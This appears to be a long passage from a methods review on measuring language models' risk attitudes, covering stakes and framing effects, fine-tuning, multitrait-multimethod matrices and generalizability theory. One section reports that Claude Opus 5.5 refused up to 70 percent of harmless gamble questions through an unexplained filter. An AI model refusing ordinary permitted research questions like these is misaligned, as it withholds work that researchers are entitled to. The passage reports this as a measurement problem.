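Suppose a model calculates the expected value of each option and always picks the larger. It turns down a sure 9 tokens for the coin flip between 20 and nothing, but takes a sure 11 over the flip. Does it have a risk-neutral attitude, or is it only following a procedure?

There is a good case for calling this an attitude, because a risk attitude is defined by what a chooser prefers, however the chooser arrives at that preference. Economists call an investor who always maximises expected return risk-neutral without asking how the investor does the sums. Someone who never bets more than ten dollars is cautious with money even if the caution comes from a rule. If the model uses its procedure everywhere, its choices are also easier to predict than most people's.

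The case against counting this calculation as a risk attitude is that an attitude should also guide choices where the calculation is unavailable or answers the wrong question. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they use a simple algorithm, not because they have a deep-seated attitude to risk. They found that earlier OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. This supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it, because a model disposed to maximize the average payoff but poor at arithmetic would behave the same way.

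A better test would separate the number of tokens from their value. Suppose the prompt says that tokens beyond the tenth are worthless. The coin flip is then worth five useful tokens on average, so a risk-neutral chooser should accept any sure amount above five. A model that only compares the printed numbers would still turn down a sure nine. Researchers could also remove the numbers that lead a model to calculate expected value, for example by replacing stated odds with a record of past outcomes. The frontier reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested stayed close to expected value in that format, so the models' procedure does not seem to depend on stated odds.

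To predict a model's choices, knowing where it stops using the procedure matters more than deciding whether to call the procedure an attitude. "Risk-neutral when it treats the choice as a calculation" is a useful description of a model, but it covers fewer situations than "risk-neutral".

### When good arithmetic looks like boldness

Research on people shows that skill with numbers can be mistaken for a risk attitude. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, give an example with pairs of coin flips. One flip pays $85 or $20, an average of $52.50, and the safer alternative pays $60 or $40, an average of $50. Someone who maximises expected value picks the riskier flip. Given a choice between $80 or $20 and $65 or $40, the same person picks the safer flip, because it now has the higher average. This person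 would be classified as bold by a test made up of pairs like the first and as cautious by one made up of pairs like the second.

The researchers looked for this effect in the Basel and Berlin data on 1,507 people and in a second data set on 522. In the larger set, which included a numeracy test, more numerate people were somewhat more likely to choose as if they maximised expected value, with an average correlation of 0.15. This made them look bold in some tasks and cautious in others. People with better numerical skills and working memory took less risk in the Columbia Card Task, where that was usually the better policy, and more in the balloon task, where more pumping brought higher rewards. The average correlation between numeracy and risk-taking was 0.01 across all the behavioural tasks and 0.05 across the questionnaires.

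Random mistakes can also look like a risk attitude. If the riskier option always has the higher expected value, someone who tries to maximise expected value but sometimes slips will look more risk-averse than someone who never slips. If the safer option always has the higher expected value, the slips will look like a taste for risk.

This is a problem for the three financial tasks that Ouyang and colleagues gave to 50 models, because taking more risk almost always raises the average payoff in them. A model that became better at arithmetic and acted on its answers would score as more risk-seeking, even if nothing else about it changed. The token price list doesn't have this bias because some of its sure amounts are below the gamble's average payoff and others are above it, so a model that calculated perfectly and acted on its answers would score as risk-neutral.

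### Ten dollars and ten million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a model's caution depends on the size of the stakes. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, with even odds, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. They had the model choose between each gamble and each of 41 sure sums, and ran each choice 50 times. The table shows how much of the average payoff each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

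| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the rise, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. The rise also shows that a model can answer one gamble very consistently without maximising expected value in general. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their answers when the researchers reworded the token gamble, but both became more cautious with larger sums.

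Diminishing value may explain part of the rise, though not in its simplest form. Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every amount by a million leaves the percentage unchanged. Claude Opus 5's results imply an *r* of about 0.4 at $10 and 1.1 at $10 million, so no single value fits. But a chooser who already has some money can behave differently at different stakes. A person who has $6 million and values total wealth logarithmically would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and about 8 percent to avoid the $10 million one, which matches GPT-5.6 Sol at both stakes. The same person would give up less than 2 percent at $1 million, so the results for intermediate stakes could help test this explanation.

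Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The models may have learned from their training data that people become more careful when more money is at stake, or safety training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are greater.

The two models that stayed risk-neutral may not be risk-neutral in general. In a separate set of gambles with no story attached, Llama 4 Maverick was risk-averse and became more so as the average payoff rose from $4 to $200. Its certainty equivalent for a coin flip between $400 and nothing was about $123. The gambles in that experiment had different spreads, and the prompts may also have mattered, since stating the expected value could encourage a model to use it.

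Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise can be sensible. A person has good reason to take fewer chances with a retirement fund than with ten dollars, and a company might want its model to do the same. But this makes a test at a single stake less informative. A risk-neutral fund manager might test Claude Opus 5 on small sums, find it only slightly cautious, and then let it manage $10 million. At that level it would accept a sure $8.5 million instead of a gamble that pays $10 million on average. The manager needs results at several stakes, including the intended one.

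### Choosing for someone else

In the token task, the researchers varied whether they told each model that the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another AI system. Five of the nine models responded to the change in recipient. The table shows those five models' certainty equivalents in tokens, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
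| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5 took slightly more risk for another AI than for itself, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick took slightly less.

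The extra caution for people may come from a guess about what they want. The task asked models to estimate the recipient's preferences, and most people are risk-averse, so a model with no risk attitude of its own could choose cautiously just by predicting people well. A researcher could check this by telling the model that the person cares only about the average number of tokens. If Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent then rose from about 8 to nearly 10, its caution would have come from a belief about the person. If it stayed near 8, the model would be imposing its own caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is also ambiguous, because the model may ignore the recipient or assume that everyone wants the highest average.

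In a further experiment, the tokens determined how many GPU cores an AI system would receive, how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person would get, at $10 per token. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards caution. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for choices on its own behalf fell by 0.51 tokens when the tokens determined GPU cores and by 1.06 when they determined steering. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these consequences.

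These shifts may not show a stronger dislike of risk. The prompts gave no exchange rate for cores or steering, so a model could reasonably treat the first few tokens as the most valuable. Setting a fixed rate and stating that each extra core is equally useful would reduce that ambiguity.

### Stories that override the numbers

Mikaelson and colleagues also put gambles into thirteen realistic scenarios. Six concerned human affairs, such as medicine and public transport, and seven concerned an AI system's own resources or standing. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, meaning it would give up more than a fifth of the expected value to avoid the gamble. Most other models chose the option with the higher expected value in almost every scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when they managed a teachers' pension fund.

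The payoffs in these scenarios come in different units and have different spreads, so the researchers put every certainty equivalent on a common scale:

position = (certainty equivalent − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome)

Risk neutrality is 0.5 on this scale. In nine of the thirteen scenarios, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than in a matched gamble of similar size and spread that had no story. The largest drop was 0.44, in a scenario about AI autonomy, and it left the model close to zero. The gap of 1.5 tokens between choosing for a person and for another AI is only 0.075 on the same scale.

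In the autonomy scenario, an AI system chooses between making a guaranteed share of its decisions without human review and gambling on a larger share. In one run, Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is true, its low score has little to do with risk, because a certainty equivalent measures caution only if the chooser wants more of the good. Offering the model a choice between a guaranteed 80 and a guaranteed 10 would test this. A model that preferred 10 would be expressing a view about autonomy, and its response to the gamble would not measure its risk attitude.

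In several replies about the pension fund, Claude Opus 5 worked out that the riskier fund had the higher average return but rejected it anyway. The reasons it gave were that a shortfall would harm teachers more than a surplus would help them, and that a fund manager has a duty to be prudent. The first reason is diminishing value and the second is a professional rule, and neither requires a dislike of uncertainty as such. These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

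Rules can also make caution look like a stable trait. In some additional scenarios, the bad outcome had an explicit consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording these prompts moved the results by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the common scale. Models were also cautious in scenarios with no such consequence, but rewording those moved the results by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a clear threshold gives the model one rule, which it applies however the prompt is worded. High reliability can therefore come from following such a rule as well as from calculating expected value.

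### What older models did with their calculations

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families to test whether the older models strayed from risk neutrality because they were worse at arithmetic. The scenarios and token conditions shifted the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' in 43 of 141. GPT-4o averaged a very cautious 0.17 on the common scale, although *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* had found it risk-neutral when it valued bare gambles.

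Two AI judges then classified 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Every model except GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these replies. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5 percent of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11 percent.

Older models mostly identified the option with the higher expected value, but they more often chose against it because of the scenario. Newer models tended to compare the numbers without discussing the scenario. Among GPT replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This is fairly strong evidence that the trend towards risk neutrality comes from a change in how models use the calculation rather than from better arithmetic.

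It is less clear that the change is an improvement. A model that ignores a pension fund's obligations is easier to predict from a token gamble, but its choices may be worse for the pensioners. Claude Opus 5 responds to such details, so its choices are harder to predict from a token gamble. None of the scenarios made it risk-seeking, so its responses are at least consistent in direction.

### A refusal is not a cautious answer

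The researchers had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 69 percent of the choices about tokens for a person, 70 percent of those in the AI scenarios and 33 percent of those in the human scenarios. It also refused some gambles with no story up to a third of the time.

The details of these refusals don't support the paper's introduction, which treats them as a more extreme form of risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. A dislike of risk should not depend so heavily on the order of the same two options. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no reason, so the researchers could not determine what triggered them.

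Dropping refusals from the analysis can make a model appear to have a risk attitude it lacks. Suppose a model would gamble in 50 of 100 runs, but a filter blocks 40 of those 50 replies and none of the others. The researcher sees 10 gambles and 50 sure choices, so a model with no clear preference appears to gamble only 17 percent of the time.

A researcher can at least calculate how much the refusals might hide. If a model refuses a share *f* of the questions and gambles in a share *g* of those it answers, the share of all questions on which it would have gambled lies between

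g(1 − f) and g(1 − f) + f

With *f* at 0.69 and *g* at 0.50, that range runs from about 16 to 85 percent, which is too wide to be useful. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the few refusals in their betting task with the model's average answer. This makes little difference when refusals are rare, but it assumes that the missing answers resemble the others. Reporting the refusal rate separately is safer.

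### What training does to risk scores

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether safety training makes models more cautious by fine-tuning models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and then repeating the risk tests. The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, which had little prior safety training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
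| Gneezy–Potters bet, out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Eckel–Grossman choice (1–6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the index fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across five models, an increase of ten percentage points in a model's score on ethical questions is estimated to lower its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. Each model was given the tests 500 times, but the estimate relies on only five changes in ethics score, the largest of which is Mistral's. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

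A fall in the scores could reflect general caution instead of a changed attitude to risk. The fully tuned Mistral bet nothing whether the prompt told it to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting risk aversion, but the model may have learned to avoid anything that looks like gambling, or it may have become worse at following this kind of instruction. A version trained only on harmlessness still bet $9.00 when told to be risk-loving, more than the $8.16 that the original model bet under the same instruction.

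The researchers found that fine-tuning changed the models' IQ-style scores only slightly. A broad loss of ability is therefore unlikely, but the models may still have become worse at working out the value of a bet. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70 to 17 percent, so its answers may have become more negative in general. Fine-tuning another copy on the same amount of unrelated text would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content.

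In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) also studied training, but asked whether any standard utility function can predict a model's choices. They gave six small models randomly generated pairs of lotteries, fitted many kinds of utility function to the answers, and tested the best one on new pairs.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-trained only | 70% |
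| Qwen2.5 7B | Pre-trained only | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Specialised in mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distilled from a reasoning model | 60% |

Instruction tuning seems to make choices follow the payoffs more systematically. The percentages need a baseline, because a model that always took the safer lottery would also be easy to predict. According to the paper's abstract, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, fit poorly. But the post-trained models that fit poorly in the results are the mathematics and reasoning models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training.

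The models' questionnaire scores show none of these differences. On a 13-item test of financial risk tolerance, all six models fell into the "average" category under a neutral prompt. So two models can get the same risk label even though a utility function describes one well and the other badly.

Wang and colleagues also used preference training to give models a particular risk attitude. They built example choices from a target utility function and trained the models to prefer them with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. With a logarithmic target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched 92 percent of new choices, close to the maximum of about 94 percent that randomness in the target allowed. Similar training could make a model risk-seeking, so whether preference training produces caution depends on which answers it rewards.

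The new attitude carried over only partly to the DOSPERT questionnaire. Answers about financial risks changed most, while those about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed less. The model trained toward the most risk-seeking target also rated risky acts as less dangerous than the other models did. Its training may have changed both how dangerous it believes those acts are and how willing it is to accept danger, and a risk-taking score alone would not distinguish the two.

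## Designs that separate the trait from the test

Two risk tests can agree because both respond to a model's risk attitude, or because both require the same kind of answer. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the form of the test rather than the property under study. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku for the highest tax it would accept in nine scenarios, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650 a year. When they presented the same scenarios as a yes-or-no vote, it voted to pay $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income.

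To estimate method variance, a researcher has to measure several properties and measure each of them in several ways.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. They proposed measuring every trait with every method and putting all the correlations in one table. They also placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between measurements of the same trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between measurements of it by very different methods.

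The matrix below uses invented data for 50 hypothetical models. It covers three traits: risk attitude, ambiguity attitude (how strongly a model avoids options with unknown odds) and patience (willingness to wait for a larger payoff). Each trait is measured by a questionnaire (Q), a set of priced gambles (G) and an agent task (T). In the gambles, the model chooses between a rising sure amount and a payoff that is risky, ambiguous or delayed. In the agent task, it runs a simulated shop and orders stock under the same three conditions.

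| | Q risk | Q ambig. | Q patience | G risk | G ambig. | G patience | T risk | T ambig. | T patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q risk | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| Q ambig. | 0.64 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| Q patience | 0.55 | 0.52 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| G risk | **0.35** | 0.21 | 0.08 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| G ambig. | 0.18 | **0.30** | 0.04 | 0.61 | (0.90) | | | | |
| G patience | 0.06 | 0.03 | **0.36** | 0.44 | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | |
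| T risk | **0.25** | 0.15 | 0.06 | **0.35** | 0.18 | 0.06 | (0.80) | | |
| T ambig. | 0.06 | **0.10** | 0.01 | 0.08 | **0.12** | 0.01 | 0.42 | (0.80) | |
| T patience | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.07 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.41 | 0.37 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities from reruns. The bold figures are correlations between different measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a table:

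1. The bold correlations should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to matter.
2. Each bold correlation should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more with other measures of its own trait than with measures of other traits that use its own method.
4. The traits should correlate with each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

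The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the others concern discriminant validity. The invented tests only partly meet the first, because a correlation across 50 models must reach about 0.28 to be significant and six of the nine bold values do. Seven of the nine meet the second criterion. Both failures involve ambiguity in the agent task. The questionnaire's ambiguity score correlates at 0.10 with the shop's ambiguity score but at 0.15 with the shop's risk score, and the priced gambles show the same pattern.

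The third criterion fails everywhere, because the highest bold value (0.36) is below the lowest correlation between different traits measured by one method (0.37). Noise does not explain the low values, since correcting the 0.35 correlation between the questionnaire and the gambles for unreliability raises it only to 0.39. The fourth criterion holds throughout, since the correlation is always highest between risk and ambiguity and lowest between ambiguity and patience. So the traits affect the scores somewhat, but the method has more influence on how the models rank.

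Someone who used only the questionnaire would find that risk attitude correlates strongly with ambiguity attitude (0.64) and patience (0.55). When another method measures the second trait, those correlations fall to between 0.05 and 0.18. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case in which people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 when interviews measured both, which looks like a general attitude to authority. When an interview measured one attitude and a checklist measured the other, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19.

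Most of the early multitrait-multimethod matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected showed poor validity. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of different traits (courtesy, honesty, poise and drive) correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The association test was unreliable, but correcting for noise in both measures raises the latter correlations to only 0.18 to 0.28.

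The researcher's purpose determines what counts as a method. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in a risk questionnaire but the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence.

### Trait factors and method factors

Reading a large matrix by eye is slow, and the four criteria don't give a single figure for how much of a score comes from the trait. A factor model does. It treats each score as the sum of an unobserved trait, an unobserved method effect and a remainder:

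score = λ × trait + μ × method + remainder

The loadings λ and μ measure how strongly the trait and the method affect the score. If every variable has a variance of 1, the trait's share of the score's variance is λ² and the method's is μ². In the invented matrix, the risk score from the priced gambles has λ = 0.7 and μ = 0.6, so 49 percent of its variance comes from risk attitude, 36 percent from the method and 15 percent from neither. For the shop's ambiguity score, the trait's share is only 4 percent.

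In the full version, which psychologists call the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, traits may correlate with other traits and methods with other methods. Three traits and three methods give nine scores, which have 45 variances and covariances. From those 45 values, the model estimates 33 numbers: 18 loadings, 9 remainder variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods.

The data should be sufficient, with 12 pieces of information to spare, but different solutions can fit them equally well. Suppose that the trait accounts for 30 percent of every score and the method for 40 percent, with no correlations between traits or between methods. Two measures of the same trait then correlate at 0.30, two that share a method at 0.40, and all other pairs at zero. Now suppose that trait and method each account for 35 percent, that the traits correlate at 1/7 and that the methods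 correlate at −1/7. Every correlation between scores is the same as before, so no amount of data could show whether the method accounts for more of the score than the trait does.

When loadings differ between tests, different solutions no longer fit the data exactly equally well. But if the loadings differ only a little, small sampling errors can change the estimates a lot. Estimation may then fail to converge, or may produce an impossible result such as a negative variance. With nine or fewer models, the usual estimation method won't work because it requires inverting the covariance matrix of the nine scores, which has no inverse.

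*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these failures are frequent even with data simulated to fit the model. It lists three common simplifications and says experts disagree on which is best. The parameter counts below are for a three-by-three design.

| Model | What it changes | Free parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated methods | Sets the correlations between methods to zero | 30 | Mistakes overlap between methods for agreement about traits |
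| One method factor fewer | Makes one method the reference, with no method factor | 28 | "Risk attitude" now means what the reference method measures |
| Correlated uniquenesses | Drops method factors and lets the remainders of scores from one method correlate | 30 | Gives no separate estimate of each method factor, and assumes that methods are unrelated |

Assuming that methods are uncorrelated can reverse a conclusion about whether the trait or the method has the larger share. If the methods correlate at 0.25 in the example with 30 percent trait and 40 percent method, the uncorrelated-methods model still fits the resulting correlations perfectly, but it puts the trait's share at 40 percent and the method's at 30. Language models seem especially prone to this problem because they receive both questionnaires and agent tasks as text, and one response habit can affect both. Campbell and Fiske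 expected methods to overlap, and thought that researchers could usually hope only for evidence of agreement beyond what the methods share.

Marsh and colleagues prefer to keep the original criteria and test them formally. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate the correlations free of measurement error, and then test, for example, whether the average same-trait correlation exceeds the average same-method correlation. Their demonstration uses 18,047 students, a sample hundreds of times larger than a panel of language models.

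### Splitting the variance among tasks, wordings and runs

Generalizability theory needs only one trait. It estimates how well a score from one set of conditions represents the scores a researcher would have accepted from other conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the two steps. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

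To measure risk attitude, a researcher could give each model several tasks, write each task in the same few wording styles, and run every version several times. The variance that counts as signal is V_model, the differences between models' averages over all tasks and wordings. The model-by-task variance, V_task, is the extent to which models change places from one task to another, and V_wording is the same for wordings. With *t* tasks, *w* wordings and *r* runs of each version,

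coefficient = V_model / (V_model + V_task / t + V_wording / w + V_rest / (t × w × r))

The table uses invented variances of 0.10 for model, 0.30 for model-by-task, 0.05 for model-by-wording and 0.55 for the remainder, with 100 calls per model in each row.

| Tasks | Wordings | Runs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.69 |
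| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.77 |

In the first row, the denominator is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.0055. Rerunning the prompt doesn't reduce the two middle terms, but the design in the fourth row reduces them to 0.03 and 0.01. The first design would still look reliable if a researcher repeated it, because two batches of 100 runs would correlate at about 0.99. Most of that agreement comes from how the models respond to one task in one wording.

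The calculation assumes the remainder is all run-to-run noise. Part of it may be a stable reaction to a particular wording of a particular task, which reruns can't average out. If that part were 0.15, the first coefficient would drop to 0.17, while the fourth would hardly change, ending at 0.68.

With a single task, the coefficient cannot exceed V_model / (V_model + V_task), which is 0.25 here. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of ceiling when language models score other models' answers, with the judge in place of the task. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60 with judges drawn from a panel of nine, and 0.80 when the panel contained only the six current models. Adding more questions cannot raise this ceiling. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, although the answer that came first then won 8.6 percentage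 points more often.

Stored replies also misled Anand at first. The service relaying the requests returned a stored copy for 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments, so run-to-run noise appeared to be zero.

Real data support spreading calls over several wordings of a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Using five wordings lowered the share of questions that models answered reliably by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the share they could answer at all by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Noise still matters for some kinds of output, such as creative tasks, where *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 10 to 34 percent of the variance to differences between runs of the same model.

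The right coefficient depends on the claim. If a company cares only about loan approvals, and loan approval is the single task in the first row, then the model-by-task variance is part of what it wants to measure. Counting that variance as signal instead of error raises the coefficient from 0.22 to 0.88, but the higher figure supports claims only about loan approvals.

Predicting a model's actual choices is harder than ranking models, because some tasks make every model more cautious. These shifts change the level of the scores but not the models' ranks. If average caution had a variance of 0.20 across tasks and 0.05 across wordings, the fourth design's coefficient for levels would be 0.57 instead of 0.69.

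A high coefficient does not show that the score reflects risk attitude. Kishore simulated language models that rated learners' writing with a built-in preference for long answers. Because every model had this preference under every prompt, the analysis counted it as signal. A habit of choosing the first option could enter V_model in the same way. The multitrait–multimethod matrix could help reveal such a habit, because the habit would also raise the correlations between risk attitude and patience.

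Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, show that models can share much of their error. They had 16 models rate school lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the error, and the models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. If all models have learned the same caution from human writing, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

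### What the size of the panel allows

All these designs estimate differences between models, so the number of models limits their precision, however many runs each model completes. The usual confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* models starts with a transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The standard error of *z* is 1 / √(n − 3), and reversing the transformation gives the ends of the interval. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent intervals are:

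| Respondents | Interval |
|---|---|
| 6 models | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 25 models | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 50 models | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 1,507 people | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With six models, the result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a near-perfect positive one. With twenty-five, the correlation is probably positive but could be weak or strong. These intervals assume that the models are independent, so a panel with several models from one family provides less information than the same number of unrelated models.

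The discriminant criteria require even more models because they compare correlations with each other. In the invented matrix, the gambles' risk score correlates at 0.35 with the questionnaire's risk score and at 0.21 with the questionnaire's ambiguity score. A researcher would need about 260 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The same chance of detecting that the questionnaire's risk score correlates more with its ambiguity score (0.64) than with the gambles' risk score (0.35) would require about 95, so strong method variance is easier to demonstrate than a distinction between two related traits. Averaging many comparisons, as Marsh and colleagues do, reduces these numbers somewhat.

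Testing many correlations at once further reduces a small panel's statistical power. When Contreras correlated five self-report scales with the Big Five traits across 25 models, the largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Generalizability coefficients have the same weakness, because V_model is a variance across the panel. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. Even with that many evaluations, the interval was too wide to show whether the score was unreliable or highly reliable.

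### What these designs have found in language models

In the broadest application so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The researchers dropped benchmarks that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, which left 48 for analysis. These don't form a full matrix, because nobody designed them to test every concept with every method. The researchers therefore grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning or refusal, and compared correlations within and between groups.

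Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, tests of reasoning correlated about as well with tests of knowledge as with each other, which gave little evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

Desai and colleagues measured method variance in two subsets of benchmarks that came closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. Among benchmarks of racial and gender bias, race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender scores from different benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.138 for a shared concept and 0.275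 for a shared format. When they reduced format to two categories, scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

Their method can also identify a mislabelled test. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A test of risk attitude has the same defect if its gambles reward good arithmetic.

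These results don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may consist of several loosely related properties, just as people's willingness to take risks differs between money and health. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which may raise correlations between very different tests. Risk studies have a similar problem. Newer and more capable models tend towards risk neutrality on simple gambles, so scores from several gambling tasks could agree mainly because the tasks all separate strong models from weak ones.

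Gringras found that format had large effects on scores when the questions stayed the same. Switching from multiple choice to open answers raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 percentage points. Compared with answering directly, one way of splitting each question among several copies of the model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same sycophancy questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Averages hide opposite shifts like these, but the interaction terms in generalizability theory measure them.

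One full matrix exists for personality, but its respondents are characters portrayed by models. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models portray 75 public figures and fictional characters, as well as personas drawn from 200 chat conversations. They measured six aspects of personality with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and open answers. Depending on the source of the personas, 63 to 75 percent of the tests met the Campbell–Fiske criteria. This result is much better than that of the invented matrix and shows that models can keep six traits of a character distinct across formats. As in other studies of characters, the differences between respondents come from the prompts, so the result is not evidence about the traits of model versions.

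No study published by early December 2026 appears to contain a full multitrait–multimethod matrix for risk attitude in model versions. Ouyang and colleagues' study of 50 models uses five methods but measures only one of the three traits. Mikaelson and colleagues' battery varies the recipient, the payoff and the story across 21 conditions, but every condition measures risk attitude through a choice between A and B. Their data could support a generalizability analysis across conditions, but with only nine models, the coefficient would be very uncertain.

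Two other works come close to a multitrait–multimethod design. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models fifteen choice tasks that cover several preferences and compares the results with preferences inferred from the models' play in games, so it includes several traits and two broad methods. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait–multimethod framework for evaluating language models, but their table pairs each trait with its own methods. Researchers need methods that cover more than one trait to make the comparisons that reveal method variance.

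The simplest way to build a matrix for risk would be to extend the 50-model study. Its self-descriptions, ratings, bets, menus of gambles and investment choices could all have versions with unknown odds or delayed payoffs. Fifty models would be too few to distinguish risk attitude from ambiguity attitude if the two were closely related, but they could show whether the format of a test affects the models' ranking more than the trait does.

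## Latent-factor models and comparison with people

If several risk tasks rank a set of models in similar ways, a researcher may ask whether a single latent (unobserved) factor could account for all the agreement. The simplest factor model leaves out method effects, so each score depends on one shared factor and a remainder specific to the test:

score on test i = λ_i × factor + remainder_i

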